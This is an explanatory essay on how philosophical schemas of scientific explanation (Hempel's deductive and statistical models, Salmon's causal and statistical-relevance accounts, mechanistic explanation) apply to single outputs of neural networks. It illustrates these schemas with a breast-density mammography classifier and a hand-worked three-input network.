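# Statistical and causal explanations of a neural network's individual outputs, and the tests of relevance they must pass

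## One output and the facts that might explain it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score, using numerical settings fitted to examples during training. Explaining one of its outputs means answering why the network gave that output for that input. People answer with statistical facts, such as how common a label is or what tends to go with it in the data, or with causal facts, such as which part of the input would have changed the output had it been different, or which part of the network produced the output. Philosophers of science have long asked what makes a fact of either kind relevant to what it explains. Carl Hempel's papers, from 1942 onwards, and the reactions to them shaped the modern debate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*.

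Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained a network to rate the density of breast tissue on mammograms, since dense tissue is itself a risk factor for cancer. The network sorts each image into one of four standard categories: almost entirely fatty, scattered areas of fibroglandular tissue, heterogeneously dense, and extremely dense. *Assessment of the Breast Density Prevalence in Swiss Women* explains that only the last two count as dense. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses this network to illustrate how philosophers' accounts of explanation apply to machine learning.

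Suppose that the network classifies one woman's scan as dense, and she asks why. She might hear any of these replies:

- Radiologists had labelled most of the training images that resemble hers as dense.
- A bright region in the upper part of the image tipped the output. Had it been darker, the network would have put the scan in a non-dense category.
- A handful of units inside the network responded strongly to this image, and those units count heavily towards the score for "dense".

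All of these replies could be true of the same scan. Researchers have built systems that produce each kind of reply, several of them for mammograms, though those assess masses and cancer rather than density.

Barnett, Schwartz and Tao (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, present a mammography network that uses case-based reasoning. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021) describes step by step how a model of this kind works. The model stores learned prototypes, each a patch of a training image. It measures the distance between patches of the new image and each prototype, converts the distances into similarity scores, and uses those scores to classify the mass. Comparing the image with earlier cases is therefore a step in the network's computation. The density network has no such step, so someone would have to look up similar images afterwards,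 and the resemblance would be a fact about the woman's scan and the data.

Replies that point to a region of the image usually come from *feature attribution*, a family of methods that score each input's importance. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) distinguish global methods, which give an input one fixed score for the whole model, from local ones, whose scores depend on the individual case. Only a local score can help explain why the model produced this output for this woman's scan.

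*DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) is an older example that uses internal units. It trained a network to classify patches of mammograms as normal, benign or malignant, and defined a unit's influence on a classification as its strongest response anywhere in the image, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the chosen class. The last convolutional layer had 2,048 units, too many to inspect, so a radiologist and a medical physicist examined only the 60 that were most often influential, looking at the images that activated each one most. At least one of the two experts recognised a nameable medical phenomenon in 45 of the 60. An explanation lists the most influential units for a scan with the experts' names for them. The influence score is computed from the network's activations and weights, while a unit's name depends on what the images that activate it most have in common. The score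 and the name conflicted in one case, where the network wrongly classified a benign mass as malignant and the most influential unit was one the experts had annotated as a detector of calcified vessels, a benign finding.

### How a trained network produces an output

The *inputs* are numbers. For a mammogram they are the brightness values of the pixels; for a loan application they might be income, debts and years in the present job. The network passes them through layers of simple units, or nodes. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function *g* to the sum:

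activation = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The result is the unit's *activation*. A common choice of *g* replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With this *g*, a unit with weights 1 and −2, no bias, and inputs 3 and 2 would compute 3 − 4 = −1, so its activation would be zero. Activations in one layer are inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the *output*. The density network has 18 layers. The first 17 scan the image for local patterns (convolutional layers), and the last connects all the resulting activations to the possible classes. The output is a row of numbers, and the system assigns the image to the class with the highest predicted probability.

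In supervised learning, the method behind all the systems above, a procedure sets the network's weights by running through many examples, each with a desired answer called the *target*, and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between the outputs and the targets. Lehman and colleagues reported in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* that they trained the density network on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women. Each target was the reading that an experienced radiologist had originally given, so the procedure fitted the weights to radiologists' judgements of density rather than to density itself.

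After training, the weights stay fixed. The input and the weights then determine the output, and anyone who has both can recompute it exactly.

### The output, the model and the world

The question of why a network classified a scan as dense is easy to confuse with several related questions. To separate them, Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, divides supervised learning into the system in the world, the data that people sample from it, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the procedure that trains the model. Explanations differ in which part they explain and which part they use to explain it. An explanation of one output may use facts about the model alone, as most attribution methods do, or also include facts about its training. A patient with no interest in the training procedure itself may still need facts about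 it to learn why the network classified her scan as it did.

Explaining a whole model is a larger task than explaining one of its outputs. Anyone who has a complete description of the function from inputs to outputs can derive from it what the network does with any particular input. This is feasible for a simple formula with a few variables, but no one can take in the complete description of a network with millions of weights, so people settle for partial accounts of particular cases. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that this divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which in their view is the kind of understanding that safety requires. Their objection concerns local explanations taken together and leaves open whether any one of them is correct about its own case.

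The network's accuracy needs a different explanation from its result for one woman's scan. On the held-out test images, the density network agreed with the radiologists' readings 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time on the simpler choice between dense and non-dense. Erasmus and colleagues propose explaining such a success rate by the training process and the nature of the training data, which does not involve the woman's scan. An explanation of her result works the same way whether the result is right or wrong, as the misread benign mass illustrates.

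"Accuracy" here means agreement with radiologists. In routine use at the hospital, radiologists accepted the network's dense-or-not assessment for 10,149 of 10,763 mammograms, or 94%, as Radiology Today reported. Lehman pointed out that the other 6% need not be the network's errors, since radiologists judge density by eye and differ among themselves. Some of the rise from 87% to 94% may also have occurred because radiologists in the clinic were reviewing the network's assessment, whereas the test compared the network with readings that doctors had made years earlier without it.

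The last kind of fact is the one in the world that the output concerns. The explanation for this woman's dense breast tissue lies in her body, not in the network's weights. The difference is clearest when someone wants to act on an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model that predicts whether applicants will repay. Someone analyzing the model may recommend a higher salary, because a higher number in that field would turn the refusal into an approval. Whether a higher salary would make this applicant more likely to repay depends on the applicant and the economy. Haufe and colleagues stress that people tend to assume it would because it changes the model's output. They compare this to treating a symptom of a genetic condition, which can change a model's output but leaves the condition unchanged.

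Scientists may still learn about the world from a network whose workings they barely know. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss Emily Sullivan's argument that scientists can gain understanding of melanoma this way if they have good evidence of how the model relates to the disease. She calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. If she is right, a perfect explanation of the output is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the disease. Beisbart and Räz also distinguish explanation from justification. The refused applicant may mainly want to know whether good reasons support the refusal, and a correct explanation of it might reveal that there are none.

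### Explanandum, explanans and relevance

Philosophers call what someone wants explained the *explanandum*, and the set of facts cited to explain it the *explanans*. If a window shatters because a child threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the throw is part of the explanans. For the mammogram, the explanandum is that this trained network output "dense" for this image.

The wording of the fact to be explained affects how much information an explanation needs. To answer "Why dense, rather than scattered?", we need whatever separates two neighbouring categories, and a small region of the image might be enough. Answering "Why dense, rather than almost entirely fatty?" would probably take much more of the image. Räz argues that such a contrast is useful because it narrows the question, but he denies that every explanation needs one, because a contrast also rules out some answers.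 For example, if a person asks only which changes to her application would have led the bank to approve it, the answer can't be that the bank should have used a different model.

Two statistical terms recur in the explanans. A *base rate* is how frequent a class or an answer is in a population or a training set, before anything is known about the individual case. If 40 of every 100 training mammograms carried the label "dense" (an invented figure), the base rate of that label would be 40% for every scan in the queue. A *correlation* is a tendency of two quantities to vary together, so that high values of one usually accompany high values of the other, or usually accompany low ones. The target comes from a radiologist and the output from the network, so an input may correlate more strongly with one than with the other.

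Far more facts are true of an output than anyone would accept as explaining it. For example, the radiographer may have taken the scan on a Tuesday, or the network may have been running on a new computer. Räz considers someone who cites the entire history behind an output: the whole model, the training, the data, and how each of these came about. He says this would not be an explanation, because no one could grasp it, and adds that some of those facts are irrelevant. A shorter list would fix the first problem but might still consist of the wrong facts.

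The standard example of an irrelevant fact is hexed salt. Someone casts a spell on a spoonful of salt, stirs it into water and watches it dissolve. All hexed salt dissolves, and this salt is hexed, so it follows that this salt will dissolve. But the spell is irrelevant, because ordinary salt dissolves just as well. A *relevance test* is a rule for deciding whether a candidate fact, even a true one, belongs in the explanans for a given explanandum.

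Researchers disagree about how much the test matters. Erasmus and colleagues hold that adding a premise about the hex to an otherwise sound explanation makes it worse but leaves it an explanation. They argue that networks of any size are already explainable on several established schemas, and that people lack understanding. They also deny that the complexity of an accurate network is irrelevant in the way the hex is. That last claim looks doubtful for a single output, because a full list of weights includes those that multiplied an activation of zero, and these could have had any value without changing the output. Beisbart and Räz find the line between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative, and note that computer scientists would hardly strive for explainability if it were so easy to achieve. On either view, someone who wants to know why her scan was classified as dense needs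 a way to sort the available facts by relevance.

### The three-input network

Disputes about relevance are hard to settle in a network with millions of weights, because nobody can check every candidate fact. From here on we therefore use a network small enough to work through by hand. This network, *the three-input network*, is a single unit with no bias and no function *g*, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

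The target, Y, is a fact in the world that takes the value +1 or −1 with equal chance. The network does not receive Y itself. It receives three inputs:

- X₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of Y.
- X₁ = Y − X₂.
- X₃ is a copy of Y.

The weights are 1, 1 and 0:

output = 1·X₁ + 1·X₂ + 0·X₃ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

The output therefore equals the target in every case. X₁ and X₂ follow an example by Haufe and colleagues. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier form of it, in which one instrument records a signal plus a disturbance and another records the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal. Here the disturbance enters X₁ with a minus sign, so adding X₁ and X₂ recovers the signal.

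X₃ is an addition to their example, and it means the weights have to be stipulated. With X₁ and X₂ alone, only weights of 1 and 1 recover Y every time. With X₃, a copy of Y, as a third input, any weights *a*, *a* and 1 − *a* recover Y, since *a*(Y − X₂) + *a*X₂ + (1 − *a*)Y = Y. Setting *a* to 1 gives the network defined above, while setting it to 0 gives a network that passes X₃ through and multiplies the other two inputs by zero. The two networks have identical outputs in every case that can occur, so no amount of data on inputs and targets could determine which one a training procedure should produce.

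Y and X₂ can each take two values, which makes four possible cases, each with a probability of one quarter:

| Y | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Output | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+1** | **0** | **+1** | **+1** | **+1** | **the case to be explained** |
| +1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The explanandum is that the network gave the output +1 for the input X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 1. Many facts could go into the explanans. The output is +1 in half of all cases, and it is +1 whenever X₃ is +1, as X₃ is here. The weight on X₃ is zero. X₁ contributes 0 to the sum and X₂ contributes 1. The target Y is also +1. All of these statements are true, and a relevance test has to admit or reject each of them.

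## Four schemas of scientific explanation applied to one output

How to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones depends on what form an explanation should take. Philosophers of science have proposed several *explanation schemas*, general forms that specify which kinds of fact belong in the explanans and how those facts must connect to the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the four most discussed schemas all apply to neural networks just as they do to anything else in science.

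Their main example is the breast-density network, which uses a standard design called ResNet-18. Its developers used 58,894 randomly selected mammograms from 39,272 women, taken between January 2009 and May 2011, and kept 8,977 of them for testing.

### Deducing the output from a law

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out the *deductive-nomological* schema ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). On this schema an explanation is an argument. Its premises state general laws and particular conditions, and its conclusion describes what happened. The argument must meet four requirements:

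- The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
- The premises include at least one general law, and the derivation needs it.
- The premises have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them.
- The premises are true.

In one of their examples, a glass thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its mercury drops briefly before rising. The laws of heat conduction and of the expansion of glass and mercury, together with the fact that the tube is glass and sits in hot water, entail this. Someone who had made the same argument beforehand would have predicted it.

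For the three-input network, the argument is short:

- Law: for any inputs, this network outputs 1·X₁ + 1·X₂ + 0·X₃.
- Conditions: X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1, X₃ = 1.
- Conclusion: the output is +1.

Erasmus and colleagues describe the same argument for a mammogram. The premises list every weight and connection in the network, the brightness values of the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to its most probable class. Together they imply that the network classifies this scan as "dense".

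A rival argument about the three-input network has the same form. The output is +1 whenever X₃ is +1, X₃ is +1 here, and so the output is +1. The argument is valid and its premises are true, yet the network multiplies X₃ by zero. Rejecting the argument would require showing that the generalisation about X₃ is not a law. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that "every apple in this basket is red" could be true without being a law, and the regularity about X₃ may be of that kind. But it looks more like a law if some lawful process in the world makes X₃ copy Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers have no agreed criterion for deciding such cases.

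Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that a trained network contains no laws. Hempel insisted that a law is more than a finite list of statements about particular things, but a description of a network's weights is such a list, and it describes one artefact made for one purpose.

Páez is right about the list, but the premise in the argument above is a different kind of statement because it covers every possible input, including ones nobody has tried. It does mention a particular network, and Hempel and Oppenheim barred *fundamental* laws from mentioning particular objects. However, they allowed *derivative* laws, which follow from fundamental ones, to do so. One of their examples was a true generalisation about how bodies fall on the moon. They were even prepared to count a statement about the temperature of sixteen ice cubes in one refrigerator as a law, because it follows from wider laws.

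The generalisation about the network must then also follow from something wider, and arithmetic is not enough. Hempel and Oppenheim counted statements like "A rose is a rose" as lawlike, but they required the laws that explain an empirical fact to have factual content when taken together. A unit with weights 1, 1 and 0 outputs the sum of its first two inputs by definition. To explain why a machine displayed +1, the argument also needs a factual generalisation, such as that computers of this type carry out the arithmetic in the programs they run. Erasmus and colleagues leave this premise unstated, but it is easy to supply, and the schema fits once it is added.

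Páez also argues that nobody can know that the premises are true, because nobody can verify which weights produced an output. His reasons are that people have no direct access to a network's hidden layers, and that deep networks have a *model identifiability problem*, meaning that no amount of training data would rule out all but one setting of the weights. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but produces an equivalent network.

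The claim about access is false for anyone who has the weights, which includes the developers and, if they publish the weights, everyone else. Anyone with the weights can rerun the computation and record every activation. The objection does hold for a patient or an outside auditor if the hospital refuses them access.

Identifiability concerns what someone can infer from data. Data alone cannot determine the weights of the three-input network either, but a person who opens the file can read that they are 1, 1 and 0.

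Even the auditor without the file may be in a better position than Páez allows, because the schema requires true premises but not proof of them. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished true explanations from those that the evidence confirms more or less strongly. Scientists generally have to settle for strong confirmation, because no finite evidence can establish an empirical law with certainty.

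These replies do not answer another of Páez's complaints. In a network with non-linear units, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so even someone who can see all the weights may be unable to tell how a given input relates to the output. The deduction is still valid, but a derivation from every pixel value does not single out the bright region in the upper part of the woman's scan, which may be what she was asking about.

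### A statistical law and a high probability

Hempel proposed the *inductive-statistical* schema for laws that give only probabilities. The premises are a statistical law, of the form "the probability of P given Q is *r*", and the fact that this case is a Q. They support, with strength *r*, the conclusion that the case is a P, and *r* must be high. For example, if most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, these facts explain why he recovered. They would not explain it if fewer than half of such people recovered.

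For the mammogram, an explanation of this kind might have two premises: the network outputs "dense" for 90% of the scans that radiologists read as dense (an invented figure), and a radiologist read this woman's scan as dense. Given these premises, her result was to be expected.

Erasmus and colleagues offer no such argument. They use the deductive schema to explain particular classifications and reserve the statistical one for the network's accuracy. In the statistical explanation, the training process supplies the laws and the training data supply the facts. So, as they use it, the statistical schema does not explain the woman's result. Páez objects that they changed the explanandum, since Hempel designed the schema for single events like Jones's recovery. He adds that they never show how details about training could amount to statistical laws.

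The swap has some merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward has argued that statistical theories are best understood as explaining probabilities, and that nothing important is lost if they do not explain individual outcomes. On that view, the network's 87% rate of agreement with radiologists would be suitable for statistical explanation. However, Hempel called the derivation of one statistical fact from more general ones *deductive-statistical* explanation, which is a separate schema. Defending the swap this way therefore means giving up the claim that the inductive-statistical schema applies to networks.

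Páez also considers two forms that a statistical explanation of a single output could take. The first links a class of inputs to a class of outputs, as the invented 90% figure does. He replies that this only restates the network's reliability. If someone asks why a reliable cat detector labelled a picture "cat", it does not help to be told that it nearly always does so for pictures of cats. The second links particular features of the input to the output, but Páez argues that the available methods are inadequate for identifying those features. His example is LIME, which varies a single input many times to estimate which features mattered. Its results do not carry over to similar images, and they can change when someone repeats the sampling.

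His point about reliability seems right. The 90% figure summarizes test results and would not help explain a wrong classification. The argument about features is weaker when the inputs already have names, as they do in a loan application. Anyone who can run the model on thousands of applications can count how often each feature accompanies a refusal. The resulting law would not restate the model's reliability, because the count ignores whether the refusals were justified.

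A worse problem with laws of this kind is that they can make an input the network ignores count as an explanation of its output. Suppose that, in the three-input network, X₃ matched Y only 95% of the time, whichever value Y took. The output would still equal Y, since the weight on X₃ is zero. It would therefore be +1 in 95% of the cases where X₃ is +1, and by Hempel's schema the value of X₃ would explain the output. The network does use X₁ and X₂, but X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1 each go with an output of +1 only half the time, so neither would explain the output when cited alone.

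Páez also notes that a trained network does not behave randomly, so its weights and input leave no probability to estimate. But when a chatbot chooses each word by a random draw, the weights and the text so far fix only the probability of each possible next word, and a statistical explanation seems natural. Hempel's requirement would still rule out explaining any word that had, say, a 10% chance.

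### Causal processes and interactions

Wesley Salmon proposed the *causal-mechanical* schema in 1984, after giving up his own attempt to define explanation in statistical terms. Under this schema, an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions that led to an event. A *causal process* is a physical process that can transmit a mark, meaning a local change that persists without further help. A moving baseball is a causal process because a scuff on its surface travels with it. A dent in the outline of a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps making it, so the shadow is not a causal process. A *causal interaction* occurs when two processes meet and both change as a result, as when cars collide.

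Erasmus and colleagues apply this to the mammogram. They treat feeding in the image and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. Together, these processes and interactions lead to the classification.

On a computer, the three-input network's inputs are electrical states in memory. The processor fetches each one, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the products. If someone changed the stored value of X₂ from 1 to 3 before the run, the change would carry through to the sum and the machine would output 3, which looks much like transmitting a mark. But an ordinary program also fetches X₃, multiplies it by zero and adds the result, so a physical process runs from X₃ to the sum. A complete account of the processes and interactions would include that process, although no value of X₃ would have changed the output.

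Christopher Hitchcock raised the same difficulty for Salmon's schema using billiard balls. A cue sets the cue ball moving and leaves blue chalk on it, and the cue ball passes on both momentum and chalk when it hits the eight ball. Only the momentum explains how the eight ball moves, but both are marks that the process transmits. Salmon conceded the point in 1997. He suggested that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance relations, and that neither is explanatory alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the combination is enough, since very different causal structures can produce the same statistics.

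### Entities and activities

Since around 2000, philosophers known as the new mechanists have developed another causal schema, largely with biology in mind. They explain a phenomenon by describing the *entities* and *activities* that regularly produce it. The description runs from set-up conditions to termination conditions and leaves no gaps. For protein synthesis, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, the activities include binding and moving along the strand, and the process ends when the ribosome releases the finished protein.

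*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes an image classifier in these terms. The set-up conditions are the stored weights and the image. The entities are neurons, filters and layers. The activities include sliding filters across the image to detect local patterns, setting negative sums to zero, and merging the outputs of neighbouring neurons. The process terminates in a probability for each class.

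In a mechanistic explanation of the three-input network, the entities are three inputs, three weights and one unit, and the only activities are multiplying and adding. The mechanism is the deductive argument read as a sequence of steps. Larger networks can be explained at different levels. Erasmus and colleagues list the relation between input and output alone, the nodes and their connections, and the electronic circuits. They recommend stopping at whatever level researchers in the field take for granted.

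Rabiza is more interested in parts larger than single nodes. He discusses how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied curve detection in an image classifier called InceptionV1. They sorted neurons in its early layers into families, traced the connections between them, and then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy the arrangement. The hand-made curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because detectors based on a misreading of the mechanism would probably have failed. The work explains how the network detects curves in general. To explain why the network gave one photograph a particular label, someone would still have to follow the signals from the curve detectors to the output.

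### Whether a computation has causes

Páez rejects both causal schemas because the nodes of a network pass on numbers, which are not physical quantities that could carry a mark or have a location. Talk of neurons and signals is therefore an analogy. Analogies can aid understanding, but they are not true descriptions, and he holds that a scientific explanation must be true. He accepts that genuine causal processes take place in the hardware, but thinks nobody could correlate them with the mathematical operations in the hidden layers. He cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm uses different physical elements.

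Engineers design computers so that electronic events correspond to operations, and programs would not work otherwise. A programmer can pause a run, find the memory address that holds a particular activation, overwrite the value and let the run continue. This physical *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, may change later values but not earlier ones. Durán's point is a good reason to leave particular memory cells out of an explanation, since the next run may use others, but it does not show that the cells used in this run had no effects.

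In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues more carefully for a non-causal reading. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and people who ask for explanations want to know how that function behaves. He argues that software in general is also abstract. A program is a specification that a computer can fail to carry out because of a bug or a hardware fault, so the program cannot be identical to what happens in any particular computer. Strictly speaking, then, causes exist only in a network's runs, not in the network itself.

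He keeps most of what a causal account would offer. A different input could have led to a different output, and this dependence holds whether or not anyone calls it causal. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changing an input can meet them. The new value no longer depends on whatever usually fixes it, it affects the output only through the function, and the change can leave the rest of the system alone. Methods that alter inputs or activations therefore remain usable on his view.

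The direction of explanation is harder to account for without causes. Since X₁ + X₂ equals the output, someone who knows that the output is 1 and that X₂ is 1 can deduce that X₁ is 0, but the output does not explain the input. The deductive schema has long faced the same objection, because people can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow. Some philosophers reply that the backward inference is usually indeterminate, as many inputs lead to the same output. Buijsman finds this reply unsatisfactory because some methods search for the closest input with a desired output, and they return a single answer when given a precise measure of closeness. He appeals instead to the order in which computers execute a program, since overwriting an output by hand does not change the input that came before it. By his own account, this takes the direction of explanation from the causal order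 of physical runs.

If so, whether causes belong in the explanation depends on what is being explained. "Why does this function assign 'dense' to this image?" is a mathematical question, and its answer would be the same if no computer had ever run the network. "Why did the hospital's system report 'dense' for this woman?" is about an event, and the answer could be a faulty memory chip. When the hardware works properly, the same facts about inputs and weights answer both questions. For example, changing X₃ from 1 to 5 would leave the three-input network's output at +1, whether the output depends on the inputs causally or mathematically. People who disagree about whether networks contain causes can therefore still agree on which inputs are relevant.

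Rabiza compromises from the mechanists' side. He grants that a network described as an algorithm lacks the physical detail that strict mechanists demand, and treats the description as a *mechanism sketch*, which deliberately omits such detail. He also borrows an example from Gualtiero Piccinini, who counts even a purely mathematical Turing machine as a functional mechanism. This imaginary computer has a tape and a device that moves along it one square at a time, and the organised activities of these parts explain what it computes.

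### Complexity and explainability

Erasmus and colleagues argue that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They call this the *indefeasibility thesis*, and it contradicts many researchers' belief that networks become less explainable as they become more complex and more accurate. In the deductive schema, if an output follows from a law and some facts, and a longer list of laws entails that law, then the output also follows from the longer list and the same facts. They give the example of a steel bearing that rolls towards a magnet. Replacing the law that magnets attract ferrous metals with detailed laws of magnetic force, friction and motion makes the argument harder to follow but no less deductive. Likewise, a causal process with more steps is still a causal process, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. The added complexity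 makes explanations harder for people to understand, but Erasmus and colleagues regard understanding as separate from explainability.

The statistical schema fits the thesis badly, because further facts can lower a probability. Suppose Jones took penicillin and recovered, but turns out to have had a resistant strain, and only 10% of such patients recover. Erasmus and colleagues would say that adding this fact makes the explanation less successful but still an explanation, whereas Hempel's requirement of high probability rules it out. Yet Erasmus and colleagues seem to accept that requirement when they introduce the schema, where they write that a gene mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it made the cancer less probable.

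Páez thinks the thesis as a whole is either trivial or false. If an "explanation" is just the set of causes behind an event, known or unknown, then every caused event has one and the thesis is trivial. If it is a true description that someone can give, he thinks the thesis is false, because nobody can give one for a deep network. Erasmus and colleagues also reject the trivial reading, because people who call for explainable AI are not asking for causes to exist. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can give a true description for a deep network, which anyone who has the weights can do.

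A true and complete description may still leave out something that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas that expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. Even if someone could trace the path of every molecule, the account would not show that almost any other starting positions and velocities would have led to the same pressure. The explanation of the three-input network's output has a similar gap. For the input 0, 1, 1, the output is the sum of the second and third weights. The first weight could have been a million without changing the output, and any second and third weights that add up to 1 would have given +1. Deducing the output from the weights 1, 1 and 0 does not show this. To discover it, someone has to work out which other weights would have changed the output.

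## Statistical relevance and its limits

One way to find out whether a fact made a difference to an outcome is to compare cases where the fact holds with cases where it doesn't. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) based an account of explanation on such comparisons, years before he turned to causal processes. He rejected Hempel's requirement that the explanans make the outcome probable, and required instead that it contain the facts that make a difference to the outcome's probability.

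### Why high probability is neither enough nor necessary

Suppose John Jones has a cold, takes vitamin C and recovers within a week. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, so taking it explains his recovery under Hempel's inductive-statistical schema. But almost everyone recovers within a week without it too, and Salmon understood from controlled tests that vitamin C does not change the proportion.

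Salmon once thought that only statistical explanations had this fault. Henry Kyburg's example of the hexed salt changed his mind, because its argument is deductive. Salmon added the case of a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Every man who does this avoids pregnancy, so the conclusion follows from true premises, but men who take no pills avoid it too.

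A fact that is irrelevant to a network's output can also meet Hempel's demand for a high probability. If a network classifies 95% of a hospital's scans as non-dense (an invented figure), it probably also classifies about 95% of Tuesday's scans as non-dense, so an explanation that cites the day of the week would meet the demand.

An explanation doesn't need to make its outcome highly probable either. Paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small percentage of them. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his untreated syphilis, which makes the disease much more likely than it is in the general population but still improbable.

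Salmon used an example from physics to answer the objection that this explanation is unfinished because medicine will one day find what separates the patients who develop paresis from those who do not. In his example, a single atom decays during a certain minute in an alloy of lead and uranium 238. The half-life of uranium 238 is 4.5 billion years, so any given uranium atom was very unlikely to decay in that minute. Learning that the atom was uranium still helps explain the decay, because the lead in the alloy is stable. According to the best physics Salmon knew of, no further fact separates the uranium atoms that decay from those that do not, so no further discovery would make the decay probable.

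### What a statistical-relevance explanation contains

Let A be a population, B an outcome and C a property that some members of A have. C is *statistically relevant* to B within A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

The vertical bar means "given". Vitamin C fails this test for colds, and so does a hex for salt.

An explanation answers a question of the form "Why does this member of A have B?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists what the answer must contain:

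- the prior probability of B within A;
- a *homogeneous partition* of A, which divides it into cells that no further relevant property could subdivide;
- the probability of B in each cell;
- the cell to which this case belongs.

No two cells may have the same probability, so cells that do have to be merged into one.

The encyclopedia's example is quick recovery from a streptococcus infection. Suppose that recovery depends only on whether the patient takes penicillin and whether the strain is resistant. Penicillin does nothing against a resistant strain, so three of the four combinations have the same probability of quick recovery and form one cell. Treated patients with ordinary strains form the other. With invented figures, the probability might be 0.9 for these patients and 0.1 in the merged cell, and if half the patients belong to each cell, the prior probability is 0.5. The explanation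 for a treated patient's quick recovery from an ordinary strain consists of these numbers and the fact that she belongs to the 0.9 cell.

An untreated patient's quick recovery is explained in the same way, although its probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Salmon accepted this. He described a game with two bent pennies, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If someone tosses the second penny and it lands heads, the explanation is that this was an improbable event of a kind that happens with a definite frequency. Salmon then added a fair penny to the game. When that penny lands heads, the probability of heads is 0.5 both before and after the penny is specified, but he still counted the result as explained because dividing the tosses by penny is statistically relevant. On his view, an explanation is a collection of the factors relevant to an outcome, not an argument for expecting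 it.

Salmon also required every cell to be homogeneous, including those that do not contain the case being explained. This gives him a second objection to citing the hex. If someone divides substances into hexed table salt and everything else, the second cell contains ordinary table salt, which always dissolves, alongside sand and gold, which never do. Dividing them into table salt and everything else makes the second cell less mixed.

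### Homogeneity and the reference class problem

A partition would be trivially homogeneous if its cells could be "cases with outcome B" and "cases without outcome B". Salmon excluded this by borrowing an idea from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A property can define a cell only if someone could decide which cases have it without using the outcome. For draws from an urn, "made with the left hand" is allowed, but "produced a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" is not, because it just means that the ball was red. A class is *homogeneous* for an outcome if no permitted property changes the outcome's probability within it. Salmon admitted that the difference between permitted and forbidden properties might be hard to state precisely.

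Hempel's own remedy for classes that were too mixed was the *requirement of maximal specificity*, which he added in 1965. If accepted knowledge implies that the case belongs to some narrower class, it must also imply that the outcome has the same probability in that class, apart from probabilities that follow from mathematics alone. This rules out explaining Jones's recovery by penicillin when he is known to have had a resistant strain. But as Salmon pointed out, it does not rule out the explanation by vitamin C, because no class narrower than "colds treated with vitamin C" changes the probability of recovery. That class is already too narrow, so Salmon asked for the *broadest* homogeneous class that contains the case.

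Both rules respond to the *reference class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different probability in each. The woman with the dense scan is one of the hospital's patients, one of its patients of her age, and one of those whose scans show a bright region in the upper part. The network may output "dense" at a different rate for each group. Hans Reichenbach, who influenced Salmon, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a narrower class usually contains fewer cases, which makes its statistics less reliable.

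Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of belief. People often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about predictions for individuals. Calling the probability a degree of belief does not settle which objective facts should constrain that belief.

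Even in principle, Salmon's rule does not always select a single reference class. He imagined an urn in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red, with no pattern within either series. The number two is both prime and even, so the second draw belongs to two equally broad homogeneous classes with different probabilities. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* points out that, in practice, nobody with finite data and computation can verify a requirement that covers every possible partition. The same paper argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for systems that make predictions about many people at once, but cannot solve it for any one person.

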